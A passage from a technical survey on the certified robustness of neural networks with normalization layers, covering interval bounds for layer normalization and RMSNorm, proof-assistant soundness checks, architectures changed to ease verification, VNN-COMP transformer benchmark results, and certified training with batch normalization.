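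A proof assistant can check that a bounding rule is correct, which would have caught errors like the max in place of a min in the tangent rule of Shi and colleagues. TorchLean's interval rule for layer normalization, which its documentation calls conservative, has three steps:

1. It bounds the mean by adding up the endpoints of the input intervals.
2. It computes an upper bound on the variance from the largest deviations.
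3. It divides the endpoints of each centered coordinate by the endpoints of a positive interval for the divisor, and keeps the smallest and largest quotients.

The third step is ordinary interval division, which is sound over the real numbers. According to the documentation, the rule is not an optimized relaxation.

TorchLean has a separate rule for its square root, $\sqrt{\max(x,0)}$. Clamping at zero does not change a variance computed in real arithmetic, but it can hide a failure in floating point. For the vector (12004, 12002), the program that subtracts the squared mean gets a variance of −16 and returns NaN. The clamped root returns 0, so a theorem about it would not cover that program.

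Lean has checked a soundness theorem for some interval rules but not for this one. TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect* states that if every node's interval is exactly what the rule gives for its parents' intervals, and the inputs lie in their intervals, then every node's true value lies in its interval. The proof goes through the network's nodes one at a time, in order. TorchLean's *Verification* lists the operations it covers: inputs, constants, addition, subtraction, elementwise products, linear layers, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine, cosine and an operation that passes its input through unchanged. Batch normalization folded into a linear layer is therefore covered, but layer normalization, the square root and the reciprocal are not. The documentation warns against treating results for other operations as proofs.

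TorchLean can still run its layer normalization rule. *TransformerEncoderVerify* describes a check on a small transformer block with softmax, skip connections and layer normalization. An outside program supplies a file of bounds, and Lean recomputes them and accepts the file if the two sets agree within a tolerance. Agreement shows that the outside program followed TorchLean's rule, but not that the rule's bounds contain the true outputs of layer normalization.

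The theorem also concerns real numbers, while the checkers compute with floating-point ones. To connect the two, *TorchLean* (2026) describes two models of float32, one that Lean can execute and one for proofs. TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* explains the method of proving the real-valued result first and then bounding its distance from the float32 result. If the correct class leads by at least 0.15 in real arithmetic and rounding changes the lead by at most 0.01, it still leads by at least 0.14 in float32.

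The method requires a proof that no number overflows. Normalization can overflow because it squares its inputs. The largest finite float16 number is 65,504, so squaring a coordinate of 256 gives infinity, and an RMSNorm computed entirely in float16 would then output zero for every finite coordinate.

TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean* describes newer tools for handling rounding errors, including one that reads an operation's code in Lean and proves a bound on its rounding error. It also describes an error bound for a transformer block that normalizes before each step. This bound assumes that bounds on the exact intermediate values are already known, so the user still needs a sound real-valued rule for the normalization. The proofs don't cover code that runs on a graphics processor.

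LeanCert has a rule that tracks how coordinates depend on one another, much as a zonotope does. LeanCert's *Affine Arithmetic LayerNorm for ML* argues that the rule is sound because each step is sound, and names a lemma for each step, including the variance, the square root and the inverse. The argument requires the variance plus δ to be positive, a condition that the documentation leaves to the implementation.

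## Architectures changed to make verification easier

The methods described so far work on a fixed network. Dividing by a quantity that depends on the input causes most of the trouble, and a designer who can train a new network may instead leave that step out.

### Dropping the division

The smallest such change keeps all of layer normalization except the division:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\,\bigl(x_i-\mu(x)\bigr)+\beta_i .$$

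The centering-only layer used by Shi and colleagues and STR-Cert is affine, so it folds into a linear layer $Wx+b$ directly before it. If $P=I-\frac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ is the centering matrix, the folded layer has weights $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)PW$ and bias $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)Pb+\beta$.

No normalization is left after folding, so a trained centering-only network computes the same kind of function as a network without normalization. This explains why Shi and colleagues found nearly the same certified radii for the two.

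Folding matters more here than for batch normalization, because each row of $P$ mixes all the coordinates. With interval bounds, centering as a separate step can nearly double every radius in a wide layer, while merging the matrices first lets some terms cancel.

Removing the division from layer normalization removes its control over scale. Standard layer normalization gives almost the same output for a vector and for ten times that vector, whereas a layer that only centers its input passes the factor of ten on to the next layer. Such factors can multiply in a deep network, and preventing that is one reason to normalize. The transformers that Shi and colleagues and Liao and colleagues trained without the division had at most three layers, so we can't infer from their good accuracy whether a model with 50 layers would train.

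A milder change would be to train with a much larger smoothing constant. With δ = 1, the reciprocal of the divisor can't exceed 1, and for the vector (3, −1, −2, 0) at ε = 2, the interval chain's upper bound on the first output falls from 1,897 to 6. The layer then acts like ordinary layer normalization where the variance is well above 1, and like centering alone where it is well below 1. It also keeps the output limit of $\sqrt{n-1}$. Someone would have to measure the effect on accuracy.

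### Batch normalization in the verification competition

VNN-COMP has included a benchmark of vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, since 2023 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the benchmark. They made the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization. The team cited Shi and colleagues as the precedent, although those researchers dropped the division in layer normalization and kept the centering.

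The competition still used the same two networks in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and sort CIFAR-10 images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes.

| Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Radius used in training | Layers | Attention heads | Patches per image |
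|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_2_3_16 | 59.78% | 2/255 | 2 | 3 | 4, each 16 pixels wide |
| IBP_3_3_8 | 62.21% | 1/255 | 3 | 3 | 16, each 8 pixels wide |

The team trained both networks mainly on adversarial examples, and added a small loss term computed from interval bounds for the second.

The normalizations use stored statistics, so they are affine and need no relaxation. The benchmark is still difficult because the verifier has to bound softmax and the products inside attention.

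It is hard to tell how much the replacement reduced accuracy, because the competition reports don't include figures for the same networks with layer normalization. An accuracy of about 60% is low for CIFAR-10, but the networks are also tiny and trained for robustness. Two convolutional networks in another 2026 benchmark, trained for a radius of 2/255, reach 83.5% and 85.4% on the same dataset, but they also differ in architecture and training method, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of normalization.

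Batch normalization also suits this task better than language tasks, because every image has the same number of patches. Text varies in length, which was one of the original objections to using batch statistics.

Each network comes with 100 images, and the verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255. The designers removed images for which an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and images that a basic CROWN-like method could easily verify, so the share of instances that a tool solves doesn't measure the share of all test images that it could certify.

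| Tool | Main technique | Proved in 2026, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | abstract bounds with branch-and-bound | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with branch-and-bound | 123 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes and branch-and-bound | 111 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | bounds combined with clause learning from logic solvers | 63 |
| n2v | zonotopes and related sets | 20 |

There are reasons to be cautious about ACT's perfect score. ACT took between about 0.8 and 1.5 seconds on each instance, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not prove in 100 seconds. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organizers also counted ten incorrect results or missing counterexamples for ACT on other benchmarks.

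None of this shows that its proofs for the transformers are wrong. But the organizers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the designers had already removed most images with known counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues report the designers' warning that this version of the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers.

There is a precedent from 2023, when the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on these same networks. Marabou first computed linear bounds and then passed the problem to an optimization solver, which could report that no counterexample existed when one was expected. The most credible figure for 2026 is probably α,β-CROWN's 123, or 61.5%.

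### Transformers elsewhere in the competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces tool descriptions that list transformers among the architectures α,β-CROWN and PyRAT handle. But the ViT benchmark doesn't include layer normalization, so its results don't measure how well either tool bounds a division by an uncertain standard deviation.

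Other benchmarks from 2026 don't settle the matter. One tests image generators, some of which are vision transformers, but Ladner and colleagues do not state what normalization these use. The two best tools solved 20 of its 21 instances. Even if the transformers use layer normalization, the benchmark would be a mild test of it because only five input numbers are uncertain. A verifier can split five input ranges into small pieces until every variance is safely above zero, but it can't do this for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image.

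The networks in a second benchmark, LinearizeNN, presumably contain no layer normalization, although its listed network types include "Vision Transformer". The tool Bright solved all 60 instances, and it supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

The new benchmark smart_turn_multimodal_2026 has one network and 50 instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck found counterexamples for all 50, and no tool verified any of them. The organizers had not yet received a description of the network when they wrote their report, so it is unclear whether it uses layer normalization. Even if it does, we would learn little about bounding layer normalization from these results, because a tool can find a counterexample just by running the network on well-chosen inputs.

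### Moving the centering into the weights

Converting layer normalization to RMSNorm preserves the network's function if the network has the right structure, unlike removing the division or switching to batch normalization. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* uses this conversion to speed up inference, and the conversion also affects interval bounds.

Suppose a linear layer $a=Wx+b$ feeds a layer normalization, and let $P$ be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its coordinates. Replacing $W$ by $PW$ and $b$ by $Pb$ makes the coordinates of $a$ sum to zero for every input. The mean square of such a vector is its variance, so RMSNorm with the same gain and δ gives the same output as the layer normalization, apart from the bias β. The usual RMSNorm has no bias, so the designer has to add β separately or move it into the next linear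 layer.

The conversion fails if there is an activation function between the linear layer and the normalization, because the function would act on the centered values instead of the original ones. Many transformers normalize at the start of each attention or feed-forward step, then use a skip connection to add the step's result to a running sum. Centering a sum is the same as centering each of its terms, so the designer can center the word vectors and the last linear layer of every step. This changes the mean of the running sum, which is harmless as long as every later operation receives the sum through a layer normalization.

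Other transformers, including the original, normalize after the addition. Their skip connections carry the output of the previous normalization, which usually has a nonzero mean because of its gain and bias. The next attention step also takes this vector as input, so removing its mean would change the attention scores. The centering therefore has to stay on the skip connection as a separate linear step.

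The conversion can make a large difference to interval bounds. In the earlier two-neuron layer, $a_1=x_1+x_2$ lies in [2, 4] and $a_2=x_1-x_2$ lies in [0, 2]. Centering these intervals gives [0, 2] for the first coordinate and [−2, 0] for the second, so the lower bound on the variance is zero and the upper bound on the first output is $2/\sqrt\delta\approx632$. Even the exact minimum of the variance over the box is zero, because the box contains the point (2, 2), which no input in the perturbation set produces.

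The folded layer computes

$$PW\,x=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}x_2\\-x_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Since $x_2$ lies in [0.5, 1.5], the mean square is at least 0.25 and the interval chain puts the first output in [1/3, 3]. The false zero is gone, but the bound is still loose because the true value is always 1 (ignoring δ). The monotonicity rule for RMSNorm narrows the range further, to about [0.45, 1.34].

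The conversion does not improve linear bounds, because backward substitution multiplies $P$ and $W$ together anyway. A verifier can also merge the two matrices internally and leave the network as it is. The conversion is still convenient for a tool that has a good rule for RMSNorm and none for layer normalization. Such a tool should be given the constraint that the coordinates sum to zero, since otherwise it will use the weaker output limit of $\sqrt n$ instead of $\sqrt{n-1}$.

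The division remains after the conversion, and with it the danger of a variance near zero.

### Elementwise replacements

Another option is to replace the whole layer with a function that treats each coordinate separately. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, proposed Dynamic Tanh:

$$y_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i .$$

The scale α is one learned number for the whole layer. Transformers trained this way reportedly matched or exceeded normalized ones on a range of tasks, including language modeling.

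The S-shape of this function is close to what normalization does to a single coordinate. Let $S_i$ again be the sum of the squares of all the coordinates except $x_i$. RMSNorm with γ = 1 is then

$$y_i=\frac{\sqrt n\,x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+S_i+n\delta}} .$$

If we replace $S_i+n\delta$ by a constant $C$, the output depends on $x_i$ alone and levels off at $\pm\sqrt n$. This is the form of the dynamic inverse square root unit (DyISRU), which Stollenwerk (2025) derived from layer normalization in *The Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*.

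Both functions increase with $x_i$ when the gain is positive, so evaluating them at the endpoints gives exact interval bounds for each coordinate. Neither function involves a mean, variance or product. Each curve is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so the verifier can get linear bounds by applying the chord and tangent rules directly when the input range has a single sign.

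If the range crosses zero, the upper line can start at the left endpoint of the curve and touch the curve at a point on the right. For tanh on [−1, 2], this line touches the curve at about x = 0.46 and reaches 1.69 at the right end, where tanh is 0.96. If the touching point would fall outside the range, the chord is used as the upper bound instead. The lower line is built the same way, starting at the right endpoint and touching the curve on the left. Verifiers already do this for ordinary tanh activations.

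The functions are also never very steep. With gain 1, the largest slope is $|\alpha|$ for Dynamic Tanh and $\sqrt{n/C}$ for DyISRU, both at zero. The verifier can read these constants from the network. For layer normalization, the only bound on the slope that holds everywhere is $1/\sqrt\delta\approx316$.

The next table compares the layers on the vector (3, −1, −2, 0). To make the ranges comparable, we choose the constants so that the first output is about 1.60 at the center of the perturbation set, as it is for layer normalization. The layer that only centers has a gain of 0.53, batch normalization has a stored mean of 0 and variance of 3.5, Dynamic Tanh has α = 0.5 and a gain of 1.77, and DyISRU has $C=5$.

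| Range of the first output | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, interval chain | [0.90, 2.90] | [0, 1,897] |
| Layer normalization, true range | [1.39, 1.70] | [0, 1.73] |
| Centering only | [1.20, 2.00] | [0, 3.21] |
| Batch normalization | [1.34, 1.87] | [0.53, 2.67] |
| Dynamic Tanh | [1.50, 1.67] | [0.82, 1.75] |
| DyISRU | [1.49, 1.69] | [0.82, 1.83] |

Interval arithmetic gives the exact ranges for the four replacements without any special rule. The width of the range grows in proportion to ε for centering alone and for batch normalization, but levels off for the elementwise functions.

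Unlike layer normalization, these functions do not adapt to the size of the input. If we multiply the vector by ten, layer normalization still gives about (1.60, −0.53, −1.07, 0). Dynamic Tanh, with the constants above, gives (1.77, −1.77, −1.77, 0), so the second and third coordinates become indistinguishable. Training can adjust α to the typical size of the inputs, but the same α is then used for every input.

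There appear to be no published certified radii for transformers with Dynamic Tanh or DyISRU. Their simpler bounds make larger radii likely, but a network might learn a large α or large weights elsewhere to compensate, which would widen the intervals again.

### Whether to redesign

In experiments by Shi and colleagues, removing the division increased the certified radius of one-layer models at least 25-fold, with little change in accuracy. Few improvements to a verifier achieve as much, and this change needs no extra computation.

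The usual objection to changing the architecture is that the proof does not cover the network in common use. How much this matters depends on who wants the proof. A company that builds a small classifier for a safety-critical device can train, verify and deploy the centering-only version, so the proof covers exactly the network it runs.

The objection is much stronger for someone who wants assurance about an existing language model with RMSNorm. Training a replacement produces a different function, and a proof about that function carries over to the original model only with a bound on the difference between the two networks over the whole perturbation set.

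Computing such a bound requires lower and upper bounds on the standard deviation, which the redesign was supposed to avoid computing. Suppose we replace the divisor in the running example with its central value, 1.871, and verify the resulting linear layer. At ε = 0.5 the true divisor ranges from 1.472 to 2.291, so the true normalized value is between 0.82 and 1.27 times the value from the simplified layer.

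The networks tested are also small. GPT-2, which is small by current standards, has about 1,600 times as many parameters as the larger network in the ViT benchmark. Normalization matters most for training deep networks, so small accuracy losses in networks with one to three layers are weak evidence that the losses would be small in large ones. Dynamic Tanh is the most promising candidate here because it has been tested in models of realistic size, but those tests measured accuracy, not ease of verification.

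The choice of benchmark also influences which methods people develop. Competition teams earn points for the networks they are given, and the ViT benchmark gives them no reason to improve their bounds for layer normalization. Adding versions of the same two networks with layer normalization, trained in the same way, would fix this. It would also provide the missing accuracy comparison and show how many of α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs depend on the replacement.

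## Certified training with normalization layers

A designer can also make a network easier to verify without changing its architecture, by training it on a loss computed from sound bounds. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to keep the bounds tight as well as the predictions correct. Most current certified training methods use interval bounds. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) note in *CTBENCH* that interval bounds still produce better networks than more precise relaxations, whose losses tend to be harder to optimize. Their benchmark, like most work in the field, uses image classifiers with batch normalization.

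### One training step

Take a mini-batch of four examples whose clean (unperturbed) values at some neuron are 3, −1, −2 and 0. These are the numbers of the earlier four-coordinate vector, but each now belongs to a different example. Suppose the perturbation can change each value by up to 1, and let γ = 1 and β = 0. A training step has four parts:

1. **Clean pass.** The network processes the unperturbed examples. The batch mean at this neuron is 0 and the variance is 3.5, so the normalized values are 1.60, −0.53, −1.07 and 0.
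2. **Bound pass.** The interval rules run through the same layers, with the mean and variance from the clean pass as constants. Dividing by √3.5 ≈ 1.87 turns the first example's interval from [2, 4] into [1.07, 2.14] and shrinks every radius from 1 to 0.53.
3. **Loss.** For each wrong class $i$, the bound pass gives a lower bound $z_i$ on the correct class's score minus the score of class $i$. The loss is $\log\bigl(1+\sum_i e^{-z_i}\bigr)$. With two classes, it is 0.31 if the bound is 1 and 1.31 if the bound is −1.
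4. **Update.** The optimizer computes the gradient of the loss and changes the weights. The normalization layer also updates its running statistics.

The bound pass adds moderate computation. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi and colleagues report that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 55 seconds with interval bounds and 30 seconds without them.

The bound pass holds the batch variance constant, even though it depends on the inputs, because the finished network will use stored statistics that don't change when an input is perturbed. The resulting bound is sound for the network with these constants. If we instead bounded the batch mean and variance over all perturbations of the four examples, the calculation would be the same as for layer normalization at ε = 1, and the first example's upper bound would be 5.7 instead of 2.14. That bound would apply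 to a network that normalizes with the perturbed batch, which is not the network intended for deployment.

The statistics are constant with respect to the perturbation but still depend on the weights, so the gradient can pass through them. Without normalization, gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking a layer's weights, which narrows its intervals. With batch normalization, halving the weights halves both the radius and the batch deviation, so the normalized radius stays at 0.53 (ignoring δ). To narrow the interval, training has to reduce the effect of the perturbation relative to the differences between examples.

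### Clean, attacked or stored statistics

Shi and colleagues use clean statistics, a practice they credit to earlier work including *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). Later methods made the choice less obvious by adding a loss on adversarial examples, which are perturbed inputs found by an attack. MTL-IBP, introduced in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma and colleagues, 2023), averages this loss with the interval-bound loss. It runs the attack with stored statistics, then computes both losses with the batch statistics of the attacked inputs. This is as valid as using clean statistics, because an interval bound is sound for any constants the network actually uses.

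Mao and colleagues found two faults in how published code handled these statistics. The first occurs when a batch is too large for memory, so the program processes it in parts and adds up the gradients. Each part then gets its own mean and variance. If we split the four examples into (3, −1) and (−2, 0), the first and fourth examples both have a normalized value of 1, although their original values are 3 and 0. Mao and colleagues avoid this by first computing the statistics for the full batch, which requires only an extra clean pass.

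The second fault is that the statistics change within a single step. Typically the attack and the robust loss used stored statistics, while the clean loss used batch statistics, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. This prevented training on a weighted sum of the clean and robust losses. Mao and colleagues use the clean batch statistics for everything, including the attack. They found that giving the clean loss some weight can improve both ordinary and certified accuracy considerably when ε is small.

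It is hard to say how much the fixes themselves contribute. For plain IBP training on MNIST at ε = 0.3, the published certified accuracy was 93.1%. The corrected code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.8% after tuning. This suggests that the fixes matter little in this case, but Mao and colleagues warn that the numbers don't cleanly separate the effect of the fixes from that of tuning. The published figure was the best of three runs, and some of the new settings were impossible without the fixes.

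A different mismatch remains after training, when stored statistics replace those of the batch. If the stored variance of our neuron were 2.5 instead of 3.5, the normalized radius would rise from 0.53 to 0.63. The final proof would still be sound, because the verifier uses the stored values, but the bounds would be looser than those used in training. The stored statistics also lag behind the weights, since they are running averages over earlier versions of the network. Mao and colleagues therefore recompute the mean and variance over the whole training population before testing. De Palma and colleagues compute their statistics from clean and attacked inputs together.

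| Method or library | Statistics in the bound pass | Statistics during the attack | Statistics in the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | clean batch | no attack | clean data |
| De Palma and colleagues | attacked batch | stored | clean and attacked data |
| Mao and colleagues | clean batch | clean batch | recomputed over the training population |

For a typical neuron, the choice probably makes little difference. Suppose attacks shift the mean of our neuron by 0.6 and leave its variance at 3.5. Pooling clean and attacked data raises the variance to 3.59, which narrows the intervals by about 1%. But if the clean variance were only 0.01, pooling would raise it to 0.1 and shrink the intervals to about a third of their width. The choice therefore matters most for neurons that vary little on clean data but shift a lot under attack.

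Attacks can make stored statistics a poor fit. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) reports that an MNIST classifier got 7% of attacked images right with stored statistics and 69% with batch statistics. But using batch statistics at inference would complicate certification, because a proof would also have to cover the other images in the batch.

### Exploding intervals at initialization

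The common recipe for interval training comes from a 2021 paper by Shi and colleagues. Earlier methods increased ε very slowly, over hundreds or thousands of epochs (passes through the data), because training often failed otherwise. Shi and colleagues traced these failures to two problems, the first being that intervals become extremely wide in a network with newly initialized weights.

Suppose each neuron in a layer has $n$ inputs and the weights are random with a distribution symmetric around zero. The affine step multiplies the average interval width by $n\,\mathbb E|W|$, where $\mathbb E|W|$ is the average absolute weight. A ReLU halves the average width, so from one layer to the next the growth factor is

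$$\frac n2\,\mathbb E|W|.$$

For the widely used Xavier initialization with uniform weights, this factor is $\sqrt n/4$ for a layer with $n$ inputs per neuron, or 6 for 576 inputs and 45 for 32,768. In the seven-layer convolutional network that most of these studies use, the factors for the second through sixth layers multiply to about 117,000.

Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the average absolute weight $2/n$ and the growth factor exactly 1. But these small weights make the clean values small too. If the standard deviation of those values over the batch is below one, the batch normalization that follows widens the intervals again, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

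We assume that the values entering the previous ReLU are independent and standard normal, and that the weights are normally distributed. The layer and its normalization together then widen the bounds by a factor of about $0.68\sqrt n$, whatever the scale of the weights. For $n=1152$ this factor is 23, compared with 8.5 for Xavier weights without normalization. So batch normalization does not prevent the bounds from exploding at initialization, and may well make the explosion worse.

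In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) found a related effect in ordinary training. Batch normalization reduced robustness to small perturbations and noise by double-digit percentages on five datasets. This result fits an earlier theoretical finding that batch normalization causes exploding gradients. In certified training, by contrast, wide intervals raise the loss, so gradient descent can counteract the widening.

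The new initialization still helped in practice. In a network with batch normalization throughout, Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the ratio between the average interval width at the last layer and the width at the input. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the standard initialization and 11.56 with theirs. In the last of the early epochs they report, the values were 11.90 and 11.24. If these are natural logarithms, the new initialization narrowed the intervals by a factor of about 110 at first, but only about 2 a few epochs later.

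This early advantage is surprising if normalization cancels the scale of the weights. It may arise partly because no normalization follows the last layer. Small weights also change faster in relative terms. The Adam optimizer's initial steps are roughly 0.0005, which is about 30% of the average weight magnitude under the new initialization for $n=1152$ but only 3% under Xavier.

### Inactive neurons

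The second problem is that interval training switches off too many neurons. In the four-example batch, the normalized intervals are [1.07, 2.14], [−1.07, 0], [−1.60, −0.53] and [−0.53, 0.53]. After a ReLU they become [1.07, 2.14], [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0, 0.53]. The neuron is inactive for the second and third examples, meaning its upper bound before the ReLU is at most zero, so the ReLU removes all the uncertainty in its value. An active neuron, whose lower bound is at least zero, passes on its whole interval.

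Gradient descent can therefore tighten the bounds by making neurons inactive, but a neuron that is always off contributes nothing to classification and receives no gradient through its ReLU. Wong and colleagues encountered a similar problem with tighter bounds in 2018, when many filters and weights in their networks became zero.

Batch normalization counteracts this by subtracting the clean mean. If training lowers a neuron's values for every example by the same amount, the subtraction cancels the change. The learned bias β can still push the neuron below zero, so normalization reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Shi and colleagues tested the subtraction and the division separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, measuring verified error, the percentage of test images for which interval bounds fail to prove the correct label.

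| Normalization | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Ordinary error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.4% | 69.9% |
| subtraction only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.4% | 68.1% |
| division only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 67.8% |
| both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.7% | 65.6% |

Division alone reduced the share of inactive neurons more than subtraction alone did, which the centering argument does not explain. Shi and colleagues conjecture that division makes optimization easier, so training depends less on making neurons inactive. With both steps, about three quarters of the neurons were still inactive.

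### What each part of the recipe contributes

The recipe uses the initialization, batch normalization in every layer except the last, and two extra loss terms that apply while ε grows to its final value. One penalizes layers whose intervals are much wider than the input's, and the other penalizes an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. The next table gives verified errors on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs.

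| Parts of the recipe | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| normalization after convolutions only | 71.1% | 69.2% |
| normalization also after the hidden fully connected layer | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| the above and the new initialization | 69.6% | 67.6% |
| normalization and both loss terms, standard initialization | 69.3% | 66.3% |
| everything | 68.8% | 65.6% |

With 160 epochs, full batch normalization accounts for 2.4 of the 3.8 points gained. Nearly all of that comes from normalizing the hidden fully connected layer, which has 32,768 inputs per neuron and which earlier networks left unnormalized. With 70 epochs, normalization alone gains only 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs.

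The other parts of the recipe need batch normalization to work. Without any normalization, the network in the previous table had a verified error of 69.9%, no better than using none of the recipe, although it apparently used the new initialization and both loss terms. Shi and colleagues explain that without normalization, training can satisfy the penalty on wide intervals just by making all the network's values small.

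Batch normalization also helped CROWN-IBP, a training method that uses IBP for intermediate ranges and linear bounds for the output. It lowered the verified error from 68.0% to 66.9%, and from 76.1% to 68.8% in a faster variant. The initialization and the extra loss terms made no significant difference to CROWN-IBP. Linear bounds are exact for both active and inactive neurons, so training favors inactive neurons less.

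The best network trained with the full recipe had a verified error of 65.03% after 160 epochs. The best earlier result with the same kind of architecture was 66.62%, after 2,000 epochs.

### Later libraries and studies

Batch normalization before every ReLU has since become standard in certified training. Mao and colleagues built it into their library, and Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, use it in every network they test. Their library, CTRAIN, computes the batch statistics from the attacked batch for methods that include an attack and from the clean batch for IBP and CROWN-IBP.

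Kaulen and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether the choice of statistics makes a decisive difference. Their own results are weak evidence that it does not. SABR, which computes interval bounds for a small box around an adversarial example, originally used clean statistics, while CTRAIN uses attacked ones. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR on CIFAR-10 with its published settings, ordinary accuracy was 79.7% instead of 79.2% at ε = 2/255, and 51.7% instead of 52.4% at ε = 8/255. A proper test would change only the statistics, but other details of the code may also differ here. The certified accuracies are not comparable because the original study used a stronger verifier.

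The effect of batch size is also uncertain. Mao and colleagues stress that small batches give poor statistics, but in preliminary experiments Kaulen and colleagues found that larger batches hurt certified training. They still used 512 examples per batch to make full use of their hardware, while most earlier studies used 128 or 256. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch, which may outweigh the better statistics.

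Since 2021, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen much more at ε = 2/255 than at ε = 8/255. At ε = 8/255, the best network of Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%, Kaulen and colleagues reached 35.35% with carefully tuned IBP, and Mao and colleagues reached 35.41% with MTL-IBP. At ε = 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.9% to about 64.5%, mostly because of losses that combine bounds with attacks. These figures are somewhat inflated because researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues got worse results when they tuned on separate images.

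### Training through a divisor that depends on the input

With layer normalization and RMSNorm, a sound training loss must include bounds on the divisor, and the gradient must pass through those bounds.

Let $C$ be the upper bound on a positive numerator and $v$ the lower bound on the variance. The interval chain's upper bound on the output is $U=C/\sqrt{v+\delta}$. A small change in the weights changes it by

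$$dU=\frac{dC}{\sqrt{v+\delta}}-\frac{C\,dv}{2\,(v+\delta)^{3/2}}.$$

Both denominators become small as $v$ approaches zero, and the second shrinks much faster. For a centered coordinate with interval center $m_i$ and radius $r_i$, the derivative of $v$ with respect to the radius is

$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial r_i}=-\frac2n\max\bigl(0,\;|m_i|-r_i\bigr).$$

This also shrinks as the ranges approach zero, but not fast enough to cancel the denominator. While $v$ is well above δ, the second part of the gradient can grow like $1/v$. When every range contains zero, the derivative of $v$ is zero, and so is the second part.

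The next table shows both effects for the vector (3, −1, −2, 0). It gives the slope of the first output's upper bound with respect to ε, split into the two parts of the formula. Weights that widen the intervals affect the bound through the same radii.

| ε | Variance, lower bound | Output, upper bound | Slope through the numerator | Slope through the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.90 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
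| 1 | 0.625 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 14 | 4.0 | 28 |
| 1.9 | 0.0056 | 78 | 20 | 778 |
| 1.997 | 0.000005 | 1,545 | 387 | 173,000 |
| 2 | 0 | 1,897 | 474 | 0 |

Just before the variance bound reaches zero, a single normalization can dominate the gradient of the whole network. Once the bound is zero, gradient descent can still lower the loss by reducing the numerator, but it gets no direct signal to raise the variance.

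The usual training tricks help only partly. Shi et al., Mao et al. and De Palma et al. all clip gradients whose norm exceeds 10, which prevents huge steps but leaves the gradient pointing mostly in the direction set by the one bad layer. Starting at ε = 0 and increasing it gradually is more promising, because the variance bound starts at its true value and training can adjust before the bound collapses.

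Some of the bounds that are better for verification are also better for training. At ε = 2, the exact minimum variance over the box is 0.125, and using it gives a slope through the variance of about 34 instead of 0. Capping the output at $\sqrt{n-1}$ stops the bound from exploding, but the cap is a constant, so it gives no gradient wherever it applies.

Another option would be to copy the batch normalization recipe and hold each example's clean divisor constant in the bound pass. The loss would no longer be an upper bound for the real network, because the real divisor changes. This need not rule out the method, since a sound verifier checks the finished network, and SABR's loss isn't a sound bound either because it covers only part of the perturbation set. No published work appears to have tested this for layer normalization.

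### Which models trained with the division

The transformers described earlier offer little evidence on this question. The VNN-COMP vision transformer trained with a small interval loss uses batch normalization, and the small language transformers and the driving models were not trained on certified bounds.

Xie and Alanwar did train with the division, although their models are recurrent networks, not transformers. Each layer starts with RMSNorm, and another RMSNorm comes before the output. Their interval method bounds every operation that acts on a single token, including these normalizations. The models have two layers and 64-dimensional vectors, and classify film reviews as positive or negative. In the perturbation set, any word can be replaced with one of up to eight similar words.

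Without certified training, interval bounds proved none of the predictions under these substitutions. One type of recurrent model was trained on interval bounds that also cover repeated copies of a text placed before the review. It reached 83.7% clean accuracy and about 75% certified accuracy on the reviews alone. The ordinary models had clean accuracies between 86% and 91%. Training was less reliable for Mamba, a better-known recurrent design. With the same added bounds and limits on the model's memory, two of three training runs ended below 78% clean accuracy.

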